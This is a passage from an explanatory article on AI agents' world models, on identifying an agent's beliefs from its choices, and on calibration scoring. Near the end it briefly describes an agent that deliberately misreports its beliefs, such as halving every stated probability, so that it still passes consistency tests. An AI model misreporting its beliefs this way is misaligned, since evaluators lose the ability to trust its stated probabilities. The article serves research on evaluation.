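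In almost every environment, exactly one policy is optimal, and each policy is optimal in an equal share of the environments. Learning the optimal policy therefore amounts to learning the right action in each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, the optimal policy for one reward gives 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, of information about the environment. A full description of the same environment needs 1,900 separate numbers, because each of the 100 pairs of state and action has probabilities for 20 possible next states, and 19 of those probabilities determine the last. *How much information does an optimal policy contain* acknowledges that even the information in the policy may not take the form of a world model inside the agent.

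### Turning choices into probabilities

An agent's behavior reveals far more about its world model when the agent has many goals. Richens and colleagues build goals from conditions that the agent must meet in order, each of which must hold now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also offer a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, that the agent can see the current state, and that it can get from any state to any other.

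Some of these goals make the agent bet on a single probability. Suppose the courier must press one of two buttons before setting out for the bridge 50 times. It succeeds if it presses green and the bridge is closed on at most k trips, or if it presses red and the bridge is closed on more than k. The true chance of closure is 0.1, so there is a 43% chance of at most four closures and a 62% chance of at most five. The best policy is therefore to press red when k is 4 or less and green when k is 5 or more. An observer can estimate the chance of closure by raising k from zero until the courier switches to green, then dividing that k by the number of trips. Here the estimate is 5/50 = 0.1, which matches the true chance.

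An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, but its failure rate limits how wrong the point can be. Let X be the number of closures. An agent with a failure rate of at most δ can press red only if P(X > k) is at least (1 − δ) × P(X ≤ k). Since the two probabilities add up to 1, this means that

P(X > k) ≥ (1 − δ) / (2 − δ),

and the same minimum applies to P(X ≤ k) when it presses green. If δ is 0.5, the minimum is 1/3, and the courier could switch at 4, 5 or 6. The observer's estimate would then be between 0.08 and 0.12.

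To get a general limit, write P for the true probability and N for the number of attempts. The agent's switching point can't be far out in either tail of the distribution of X, because both tails must have at least the minimum probability. By a standard result, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the chance that a quantity is t or more standard deviations above its average is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same is true below the average. So

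(1 − δ) / (2 − δ) ≤ 1 / (1 + t²), which gives t² ≤ 1 / (1 − δ).

The standard deviation of X is √(NP(1 − P)). Dividing by N turns the switching point into an estimate P̂ of the probability. Each attempt involves two sub-goals and the first button press is another, so the depth of the goal is n = 2N + 1. The result is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

### Common and rare events

The table applies this bound to an agent with a failure rate of at most 10% on goals of depth 101, which allow 50 attempts. The last column shows what the agent could believe about the event and still press the right button for every value of k, if it acts on its beliefs.

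| True probability | Error the bound allows | Allowed error as a share of the probability | Beliefs that give the right choice every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 15% | 0.490 to 0.510 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 45% | 0.093 to 0.113 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 148% | 0 to 0.014 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 471% | 0 to 0.014 |

In all four cases, any wrong choice would have a failure rate of at least 20%, so this agent has to make every choice correctly. Its beliefs about common events must therefore be within about one percentage point of the truth, which is much stricter than the general bound.

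The agent needs to know almost nothing about rare events. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on each attempt, there is a 61% chance that it won't happen in 50 attempts. An agent that believes the event is impossible presses green every time, which is always the right choice. The same belief lost the courier about 3 minutes a trip when it had a one in 1,000 chance of falling into the river. Only goals of this kind with at least 693 crossings, which means a depth of 1,387, would expose that mistake.

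Other goals could reveal much sooner that an agent treats a rare event as impossible. Suppose the agent must bet either on an event with a probability of 1% or on a fair coin landing heads seven times in a row (0.78%). An agent that considers the event impossible bets on the coin, so its failure rate relative to the best choice is 22%. If the environment contains something that works like a fair coin, an agent that does well at every goal up to depth 101 must know more about rare events than the theorem guarantees. The theorem guarantees less because its proof uses only goals that compare one transition with itself.

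The theorem does exclude some models that work well for a single goal. The model that predicted 13 minutes for every bridge crossing was value equivalent for a courier that wanted short trips. But that model implies that the bridge never closes, so the courier would bet on no closures in 50 trips and succeed 0.5% of the time.

Even an agent that usually fails at long tasks needs an accurate world model. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but does so on goals of depth 10,001, the bound on the error for an event with a probability of 0.5 is 0.022. Over thousands of attempts, one of the two bets is almost certain to win unless k is very close to the expected number, so even a weak agent has to know which one. The theorem therefore also limits what training can achieve. Richens and colleagues argue that if the data don't allow anyone to learn how an environment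 works, no agent can be sure of doing well at long tasks there without learning more as it goes.

### Immediate goals

This result depends on the depth of the goals, because an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next state without containing any world model. Suppose the courier wants to be inside a yard at the next step and can try either of two gates. It only needs to know which gate is more likely to be open, so it makes the same choice whether the gates are open 90% and 80% of the time or 9% and 8% of the time.

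To prove this, Richens and colleagues consider an environment in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the probability of each outcome. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can never rule out this environment, so the choices put no limit on any of the probabilities.

The courier's choices between the bridge and roads of various lengths revealed a probability only because the observer knew the lengths. Goals about the next state provide no known quantity to compare with the unknown probability. In deeper goals, the number of successes required is that known quantity.

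### The test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method in the 20-state environment mentioned earlier, which had five actions, each leading to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The table shows the average error for some of the combinations they tested.

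| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Increasing the goal depth beyond 50 barely improved the estimates. Since 500 steps give an agent only five examples of each state-action pair on average, the remaining error was probably in the agents' own beliefs, which deeper goals can reveal more precisely but can't correct.

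The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't cover them, but the method still worked. The researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one. It doesn't test the theorem's more surprising implication, that agents trained without a model acquire one anyway.

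### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof applies only to agents that never choose at random. Random choice creates a loophole, because a courier that tosses a coin to decide which button to press succeeds half the time, whatever the chance that the bridge is closed. Since no agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, the coin-tosser's failure rate never exceeds 0.5, even though it knows nothing about the bridge.

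Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that even partly random choices reveal the transition probabilities if the agent's failure rate is below 0.5. The randomness makes the estimates less precise. For 50 attempts, a failure rate of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.5, it raises the allowed error from 0.075 to 0.12.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. A goal such as "at most 25 closures in 50 trips" covers more than 600 trillion sequences of events. A simpler goal offers a choice between just two, one where an event happens several times in a row and one where it repeatedly fails to happen. Suppose the courier would rather bet on 21 open crossings in a row than on a single closure, but would rather bet on the closure than on 22 open crossings in a row. If it is choosing optimally, the chance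 of closure must be between 9.9% and 10.3%. With these goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n as the depth n increases, faster than the 1/√n of the general bound.

The result also covers agents that can't see the true state of the environment, but the goals still refer to that state, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell that it has. After the first choice, the agent can move at random, because there is no deadline and it will eventually make all the required attempts. The goals therefore test only whether the agent can work out which bet is more likely to win. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead, it might need no model. For example, in an environment where every state looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

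### Good performance on average

Real agents rarely do well at every single goal, so a bound on average performance is more useful. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, derives one by reducing prediction to bets. The agent bets for or against some outcome of a given series of actions. If the outcome has probability p, the agent's failure rate on that bet is

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m), where m = |p − ½|

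and w is the probability that the agent backs the less likely side. If p is 0.9, an agent with a failure rate of 5% can back the wrong side at most 6% of the time. If p is 0.52, it can do so 65% of the time, because the two sides are almost equally good. Good average performance therefore requires the agent to get the clear cases right but not the close calls.

Even perfect bets of this kind reveal only whether each probability is above or below one half. Nayebi constructs two environments that have different probabilities but call for the same bets. An observer can estimate the probability itself by offering the agent a choice between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. An agent that puts the chance of closure at 10% prefers the bet on closure to the 5% lottery, but prefers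 each of the other lotteries to the bet. It picks the bet in one case out of ten, which gives an estimate of 10%. The lotteries serve the same purpose as the roads of different lengths.

With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of these estimates is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the agent's average failure rate. With ten lotteries and an average failure rate of 1%, the typical error can be as large as 0.15. The limit is loose because a wrong choice does little harm when the lottery's chance of winning is close to the probability being estimated.

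A low average error can also include large individual errors. If the average error is 0.04, the agent could be slightly wrong about every transition or completely wrong about 4% of them. Nayebi proves a version of the theorem for agents that can see the true state. In it, the upper bound on the average error includes a term slightly larger than the average failure rate, and deeper goals don't remove that term.

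When an agent can't see everything, it may need to remember the past. Suppose a bridge is closed 80% of the time after a stormy night and 20% after a calm one, and the two are equally common. An agent that forgets the weather has to bet the same way every morning on whether the bridge is closed, so it wins half of its bets. An agent that remembers wins 80%. The forgetful agent's failure rate, measured as its shortfall relative to that 80%, is 37.5%. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent with a low failure rate can't treat two histories as the same if they call for opposite bets and neither is a close call.

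But this applies only to distinctions that the goals test. If nobody asks the courier to bet on anything that depends on the weather, the courier loses nothing by forgetting the weather. If almost all the questions have the same answer, an agent that always gives that answer will do well, just as the courier that always took the road was a perfect regulator. Nayebi therefore assumes that each answer is clearly right in a reasonable share of the tests.

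Hidden states also make it hard to test an agent twice in the same situation. Goyal and Yadav avoid this problem in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* by assuming that the environment regularly restarts, so an observer can recreate a history and test the agent again. They prove that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must contain a model that predicts its observations. The observer can also accept any history that should leave the agent with nearly the same beliefs, which adds only a small error and exponentially reduces the number of attempts.

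### Changing environments

All these agents have many goals in an environment that follows fixed rules. An agent that must also cope with changes to the environment needs to know more. Suppose the wardens raise a red flag whenever they close the bridge. The flag and the closures always occur together, so the courier can use the flag to choose a route without knowing which causes the other. Then the courier learns that vandals have stolen the flag. It will ignore the empty flagpole if it knows that closures cause the flag to go up, but if it thinks the flag causes the closures, it will conclude the bridge is open.

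*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, which covers what causes what as well as how often things happen together. Each change is an intervention that directly sets or alters one part of the environment, and the agent knows which change has taken place. An agent that has to discover the change itself needs at least as much knowledge.

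The proof again uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose someone tells the courier that a strike has closed the bridge with probability q, and that otherwise conditions are normal. If the normal chance of closure is p, the overall chance is q + (1 − q)p. The courier should switch to the road when this reaches 1/3, which happens at a q of about 0.26 if p is 0.1. An observer can therefore calculate p from the switching point. The observer can work out the whole causal structure that affects the agent's goal by mixing interventions on other parts of the environment in the same way.

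When regret is small, the possible error in the agent's causal model grows in proportion to the regret, and the agent may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with a slightly inaccurate causal model can keep its regret proportional to the error. The theorem applies to almost all environments, but the exceptions include some in which a factor changes only the spread of the outcomes. In the trolley example, the robot did not need to know how strong the jolts were. The proof assumes that the agent's action doesn't affect the environment, as when a courier's choice of route has no effect on whether the bridge is open. Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without this assumption. They also expect that an agent that can handle fewer changes would have learned only part of the causal model.

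### What the proofs leave open

The theorems show that the information is in the agent's policy, but not how the agent stores it. A courier could have a table listing the right button for each value of k. An observer could work out the chance of closure from the table, even though nothing in the courier predicts whether the bridge will be open. Such a table would soon become impractical, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. That is a good reason to expect a very general agent to have something more compact, such as a model it can plan with, but the theorems don't prove that it does.

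An agent may also know more than its choices reveal. If it has an accurate model but plans badly, it will fail often, and the theorems will guarantee little about the model's accuracy. A variant of the theorem by Richens and colleagues recovers the agent's own model, accurate or not, by assuming that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. None of the proofs covers the probabilities an agent states, which can differ from those its choices imply.

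Success at the tested goals also doesn't make an agent calibrated about anything else. An agent that treats every event with a probability below 1.4% as impossible can choose perfectly in all the tests with 50 attempts, but it is overconfident about each of those events. This matters most when a rare event does permanent damage, like the breakdown that made the courier's risky contract a bad choice over 100 days. The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't apply to such an environment, because it assumes that the agent can always get back to any state, which is impossible for a robot that has broken down permanently.

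## How an agent's beliefs can be identified

An evaluator can't score an agent's calibration without knowing what probabilities the agent assigns. The agent's choices are rarely enough to identify them, because those choices depend on its goals as well as its beliefs. An evaluator can learn more by controlling the agent's goals or, if the agent is a language model, by asking it questions or examining its internals. These methods all rely on assumptions that are hard to check.

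### One choice, several explanations

Suppose the courier robot always takes the 20-minute road instead of the bridge. It might be badly calibrated and believe that the bridge is closed half the time, which would make the average bridge trip 25 minutes. Or it might correctly believe that the bridge is closed 10% of the time but have an unusual goal, disliking long delays so much that it counts a 40-minute trip as 160 minutes. It would then value the bridge at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 160 = 25 minutes, and would still take the road.

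An observer can tell the two robots apart by giving them a different choice. Suppose a ferry takes either 10 or 40 minutes with equal probability, whatever happens at the bridge, and both robots know this. If the only alternative is a 30-minute road, the robot that minimises average time takes the ferry, which averages 25 minutes. The robot that heavily penalises long delays treats the ferry as equivalent to an 85-minute trip, so it takes the road. Because the ferry's odds are known, this choice shows how heavily each robot penalises a 40-minute trip, and the observer can then work out what each one believes about the bridge.

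### Savage's theorem and state-dependent utility

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage turned this idea into a general theorem. He considered an agent that ranks every possible gamble, where a gamble assigns an outcome to each state of the world. If the ranking satisfies certain consistency axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, and only one set of probabilities fits its choices.

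However, the probabilities are unique only if an outcome has the same value in every state. Suppose a robot has the correct belief of 0.1 but counts every minute nine times as heavily on days when the bridge is closed, perhaps because its customers are less patient then. The table compares the penalty that each of the three robots assigns to each option.

| Robot | Believed chance of closure | Bridge | 20-minute road | Ferry | 30-minute road |
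|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts all minutes equally | 0.5 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Counts a 40-minute trip as 160 | 0.1 | 25 | 20 | 85 | 30 |
| Counts minutes ninefold when the bridge is closed | 0.1 | 45 | 36 | 45 | 54 |

Each figure in the bottom row is 1.8 times the figure above it, and the same ratio would hold for any other route. The two robots will therefore always make the same choices, even though one is calibrated and the other thinks closures are five times as common as they are.

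Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, sets out the general version. Let μ(s) be the agent's probability for state s, and let u_s be its utility function in that state. Now take any other probabilities μ̃(s), as long as none is zero, and rescale the utilities to

ũ_s = (μ(s) / μ̃(s)) × u_s.

The expected utility of every gamble is the same as before, because μ̃(s) × ũ_s = μ(s) × u_s in each state. An observer who knew the agent's complete ranking of gambles still couldn't tell which probabilities it holds.

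In Tsakas's main example, a man is paralysed and his wife privately believes he has a 10% chance of recovering. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, but she will pay at most $10,000 for it. She offers so little because she values a dollar 81 times as much in a future where he is well and they can spend it together. An observer who assumed she valued a dollar equally either way would wrongly infer that she gives him a 90% chance of recovering.

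Paying her for accurate forecasts doesn't solve the problem. Under a quadratic scoring rule like the Brier score, the report that maximises her expected utility is also 90%. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster has no other stake in the outcome. Tsakas shows that no payment scheme can solve this in general, because two people with different beliefs but the same ranking of gambles will give the same report.

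This would matter to an employer who used her belief as a forecast of her husband's recovery, and it matters to anyone scoring calibration. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict which policies she will buy, because all the possible explanations predict the same purchases. Savage admitted in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious", but said he could live with it until a better solution appeared.

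Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, proposes asking about something related in which the agent has no stake. Suppose the husband has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug in a trial, and otherwise gets a placebo. Once his health is settled, his wife doesn't care which one he took, so her bets on that question are honest. Suppose these bets show that she would put the chance of a placebo at 25% if he recovered and 56.25% if he didn't. Her overall chance of recovery, x, must then satisfy

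0.25x + 0.5625(1 − x) = 0.5,

which gives x = 0.2. The chance that he takes the placebo and recovers is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so his chance of recovery on the placebo is 0.05 / 0.5, or 10%. This is the belief she had before anyone mentioned the drug.

The method assumes that, given her husband's health, she doesn't care which pill he took. This is far more plausible than the assumption it replaces, that she doesn't care about his health. The method also assumes that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, argues that any complete solution must draw on preferences that go beyond choices.

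Even if utility is the same in every state, Savage's probabilities may not be the agent's real beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that an agent could satisfy the axioms by a process that has little to do with its beliefs and desires, although the *Notes* consider genuine beliefs the better explanation. Richens and colleagues note that it may be possible to assign a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random.

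### Agents that may be irrational

Savage's agent always chooses what it prefers. If an agent can make mistakes, many more explanations fit its behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. False beliefs, biases and limited foresight are part of the planner.

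They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the agent wants. The usual way to choose between theories that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest, but here that can favour absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Three explanations of the courier's behaviour are then about as simple as any explanation can be:

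- The courier wants nothing and takes the road by reflex.
- It wants to take whatever action it takes, and always does what it wants.
- It wants to avoid whatever action it takes, and always does the opposite of what it wants.

Simplicity also can't distinguish an agent that plans well from one that has the opposite goal and gets every decision backwards. For example, a robot that plans well to save time behaves exactly like one that tries to waste time and always chooses wrongly, and the two descriptions are about equally long. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the explanation most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is.

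The planner includes the agent's beliefs, so an observer who can't identify the planner can't identify the beliefs either. Yet people regularly infer each other's beliefs and wishes, and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what counts as a sensible goal or a normal mistake, and that a machine would need similar assumptions to do the same.

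Researchers can make such assumptions by limiting the kinds of error an agent can make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) considers agents in a simple grid world that may have false beliefs and may overvalue immediate rewards, but otherwise plan sensibly. The paper uses Bayes' rule to infer their preferences, beliefs and biases together from their actions. Even with these restrictions, when only a few actions are observed, they often fit more than one set of preferences.

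### Fixing the goals

Someone evaluating an AI agent can assign its goals, which an observer of people usually can't do. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this work alongside similar work in economics, and reports that both fields struggle because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Richens and colleagues instead infer the world model from the policy and the goal. They need to observe the agent pursuing several goals, just as inverse reinforcement learning requires observations of an agent in several environments.

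Their main theorem applies only to an agent that succeeds in reality. The variant that recovers the agent's own world model, M, requires only that

P_M(success with its policy) ≥ (1 − δ) × P_M(success with the best policy).

The same algorithm then recovers M, with the same error bound. For example, suppose the courier believes that the bridge is closed 30% of the time, when the true rate is 10%. It must again press green to bet on at most k closures in 50 trips, or red to bet on more than k. It switches from red to green at k = 15, so the observer's estimate is 15/50 = 0.3. When k is 10, the courier presses red and succeeds only about 1% of the time, while pressing green would have succeeded 99% of the time. The main theorem gives almost no information about an agent that fails this often, but the variant recovers its belief exactly. An evaluator can then compare that belief with the true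 rate.

This method requires much less than Savage's theorem. The observer needs to see only what the agent chooses, not how it ranks all its options, and δ allows for imperfect planning. But it assumes that the agent has a world model, acts consistently with it and adopts the goals it receives. If the courier cared nine times as much about winning when the bridge is closed, its bets would mislead the observer in the same way as its choice of route.

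An observer can partly check these assumptions by including goals for which the right choice is obvious. A bet on at most 50 closures in 50 trips can't lose, so a courier that presses red is not pursuing its assigned goal competently, whatever it believes. Passing such checks doesn't prove that the agent pursues every other goal as competently.

### Predicting behaviour under new conditions

One reason to infer an agent's beliefs is to predict what it will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate the limits of such predictions. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to a causal model, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the environment where observers have seen it act.

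Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In the patients seen so far, 40% have good blood pressure. Treatment A helps half of these patients and B helps all of them. Each treatment helps a third of the other patients. Suppose doctors now give everyone a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. It may seem obvious that the AI will choose B, but two causal models fit the data perfectly and disagree about this:

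| | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Observed patients | 40% | 60% |
| After the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| After the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The models can disagree because patients whose blood pressure is already good may differ in other ways from patients who need a drug to improve it. Nobody can tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has learned.

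The data do limit what the AI could believe. Bellot and colleagues show that the smallest advantage it could expect from B is

P(good blood pressure and success with B) + P(good blood pressure and failure with A) − 1.

Here the minimum is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, and a similar calculation gives a maximum of 0.8, so the AI might consider B anywhere from 40 percentage points worse to 80 points better. If 90% of the observed patients had good blood pressure and the treatments worked equally well for them, the minimum would be 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35, and an observer could be sure that the AI would choose B. Predictions are therefore safer when the new conditions were common in the observed data. Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the range.

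Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can't rule out any decision if the agent knows that something has changed but not how. Prediction is also harder if the agent's beliefs about the original environment may be wrong. In the example, if its probability for any event may be off by up to 0.1, B's advantage could be anywhere from −0.55 to 0.88, rather than from −0.4 to 0.8. An observer can therefore learn little about what an agent believes in unfamiliar conditions from evidence that it is well calibrated in familiar ones.

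### Asking, probing and offering bets

Evaluators can identify a language model's beliefs in more ways than these theorems assume. They can ask it for a probability, train a probe on its internal activations, or offer it bets and see which ones it takes.

An evaluator can ask a model for a probability on any question, even if the model's internals are private. But the answer may not reflect the model's beliefs, because training may have taught it to produce numbers that sound suitably cautious or confident. Economists encourage people to answer honestly by paying them for accuracy, but it is hard to find a reward that verifiably motivates a language model. People who have just stated a belief may also adjust their next choice to match it. With a language model, an evaluator can avoid this problem by asking for the belief and the decision in separate conversations.

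A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never states, but this does not show that the model uses the information. Suppose a courier's camera records the weather, and a probe learns to predict bridge closures from the courier's activations. The courier may ignore the weather when it chooses a route, and may never have connected wind with closures. The probe could have learned that connection from its own training examples, which researchers labelled with the right answers. Richens and colleagues warn that it can then be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or split between them.

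Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing the representation and seeing whether the model's answer changes. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, did this with questions that came with a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York. While the model reasoned, they copied its internal representations into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe them, then counted how often the description mentioned Paris and how often it mentioned New York.

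In Google's Gemma-3, the typical gap between these two shares was 0.45 in favour of the true answer when the prompt contained no false claim. When the prompt included a false claim, the gap favoured the false answer, by 0.22 if the claim was attributed to an anonymous Reddit post and by 0.40 if it was attributed to the Encyclopaedia Britannica. Strengthening the representation of a chosen answer made the model give that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, which is good evidence that the representations affect what the model does. But the researchers define a belief as whatever guides the response, whether or not the model holds it to be true, and the gap isn't a probability, so an evaluator can't measure calibration by comparing the gap with frequencies.

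Bets reveal the probabilities implied by a model's decisions without requiring access to its internals. Their main weakness is that the evaluator has to assume the model is trying to win. With enough bets, an evaluator can notice careless mistakes, but a consistent error in planning looks the same as a wrong belief.

### Testing whether stated probabilities guide decisions

No single method is enough, so evaluators can check one against another. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a model's stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind its decisions. The test doesn't assume anything specific about the model's preferences, and it has two conditions that the stated probabilities must meet.

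The sufficiency condition is that once we know the stated probability, also knowing the model's action doesn't help us predict the outcome. Suppose the courier states a 20% chance that the bridge is closed on each of 100 days. On 50 of those days it takes the road, and the bridge turns out to be closed on 15 of them. On the other 50 it takes the bridge, which is closed on 5. The forecast is perfectly calibrated on these days, since the bridge was closed on 20 of the 100. But the courier's choices separate risky days from safe ones, so it must be using information that its forecast leaves out.

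The monotonicity condition is that as the stated probability rises, the choices shift towards actions that are relatively better if the event happens. To see why this is also necessary, imagine a model that states random numbers and acts at random. It meets the sufficiency condition because its actions carry no information at all. For a yes-or-no event, let q_a(p) be the share of cases in which the model takes action a after stating p. Let d_a be how much better that action is when the event happens than when it doesn't. Then

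Σ q_a(p) × d_a

must not fall as p rises. The researchers don't need to know the values of d_a, because they check whether any set of values would work.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meets both conditions exactly when its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a nearly rational agent that really holds the stated beliefs. A nearly rational agent may make random mistakes and tend to stick to default behaviour, but its preferences can't depend directly on the evidence. If they could, any behaviour could be rational without any beliefs about the outcome.

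They applied the tests to four medical tasks. Two used real patient records, for structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used cases generated from an expert's probability models of fever and crying in children. The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama-4 Scout, all from 2025. For each of 200 cases per task, they asked the model for the probability of the condition and, in a separate conversation, to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They repeated this five times.

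All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure how badly they failed, Yamin and colleagues trained one program to predict the true condition from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from the probability and the action.

| Model setting | Average reduction in squared error from adding the action |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% |
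| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% |

The action clearly improved the predictions in only eight of the 16 combinations, including all four for heart disease. The stronger models' statements therefore captured most of what their decisions revealed. Rounding could explain part of the remaining gap. If a model states 15% but its decisions distinguish between 12% and 18%, its actions will add information even though it isn't hiding anything.

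All 16 combinations still failed after the stated probabilities were recalibrated. Recalibration can't separate the risky days from the safe ones if the courier states 20% for both.

The results for monotonicity were better. Nine combinations showed a clear rise at every step where the choices changed, six were consistent with the condition but could have been flat in places, and one, Llama on fever, violated it. No model showed a clear rise on diabetes. Llama had the strongest rise of all on the crying task but also the worst sufficiency score there, which shows that a model's decisions can follow its stated probabilities closely and still draw on much information beyond them.

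The researchers also checked whether the stated probabilities agreed with each other. If a courier says that 20% of days are windy, and that the bridge closes on half of the windy days and none of the calm ones, it should put the overall chance of closure at 10%. The language models' probabilities were typically much less consistent in this way than those of a standard statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

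Yamin and colleagues stress that passing their tests doesn't prove that a model believes what it states, because a sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. Even a simple agent could do this by halving every probability before stating it. The halved probabilities would sort the cases into the same groups and the same order, so they would meet both conditions whenever the agent's true beliefs did. The tests can't detect the halving because they don't specify the agent's preferences, and a suitable change in preferences can always explain the lower numbers. To find out whether the stated probabilities are the agent's beliefs, an evaluator also needs decisions whose payoffs are known and that the agent is really trying to get right.

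## Which measures of calibration matter for decisions

A calibration score averages over all the scored forecasts, including those that no decision depends on. It also doesn't account for where the agent's decision thresholds lie. Two agents can therefore have the same score even if only one agent's errors make its decisions worse.

Suppose again that one day in five is windy, and that the bridge closes on half of the windy days and none of the calm ones. Two forecasters correctly give closure a probability of 0 on calm days. On windy days, the pessimistic forecaster gives 0.75 and the optimistic one gives 0.25.

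| Forecast on windy days | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Average trip, 20-minute road | Average trip, 31-minute road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0 | 0.05 | 12 min | 13 min |
| 0.75 (pessimistic) | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 12 min | 14.2 min |
| 0.25 (optimistic) | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 13 min | 13 min |

When the road takes 20 minutes, the courier's threshold is 1/3. The pessimistic forecast never crosses it, but the optimistic one crosses it on every windy day and sends the robot to the bridge. When the road takes 31 minutes, the threshold is 0.7, and the pessimistic forecast causes the bad decisions instead. Neither score shows which forecaster is better for a given courier.

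Irrelevant forecasts can also hide the problem. If the score also covers nine bridges that the robot never uses, and the robot's model forecasts those perfectly, the optimistic forecaster's calibration error falls from 0.05 to 0.005, but the robot still loses a minute a trip with the 20-minute road.

### Scores as averages over thresholds

The Brier score averages over all thresholds. Suppose the road could take any time from 10 to 40 minutes, so the courier's threshold is t = (road time − 10)/30. Compared with always taking the faster route, the courier loses 30t minutes if it takes the road when the bridge is open, and 30(1 − t) minutes if it takes the bridge when it is closed.

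Leave out the factor of 30. A courier with forecast p takes the road whenever t is below p, so its average loss over all thresholds is

∫₀ᵖ t dt = p²/2 if the bridge is open, and ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²/2 if it is closed.

This is half the Brier score, which therefore gives every threshold equal weight. Equal weighting suits a courier whose road is equally likely to take any time from 10 to 40 minutes.

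Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that other proper scores fit the same pattern with different weights. The proof is short for smooth scores. Let S₁(p) be the penalty for stating p when the event happens, and S₀(p) the penalty when it doesn't. A forecaster that believes q expects a penalty of qS₁(p) + (1 − q)S₀(p). A proper score makes this smallest at p = q, so its slope there must be zero:

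qS₁′(q) + (1 − q)S₀′(q) = 0.

Now define w(q) = S₀′(q)/q. The equation gives S₁′(q) = −(1 − q)w(q), and integrating both slopes gives, apart from constants,

S₀(p) = ∫₀ᵖ t w(t) dt and S₁(p) = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) w(t) dt.

These are the courier's losses again, with each threshold t weighted by w(t). The weight can't be negative. The slope of the expected penalty is w(p)(p − q), so a negative weight would reward forecasters for reporting probabilities further from what they believe.

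For the Brier score, the weight w(t) is 2 at every threshold. For the logarithmic score, it is 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.01 gets about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5. That makes the logarithmic score a better guide to decisions about rare but severe outcomes. The share of correct yes-or-no answers, still the most common measure in machine learning, uses only the threshold of 0.5.

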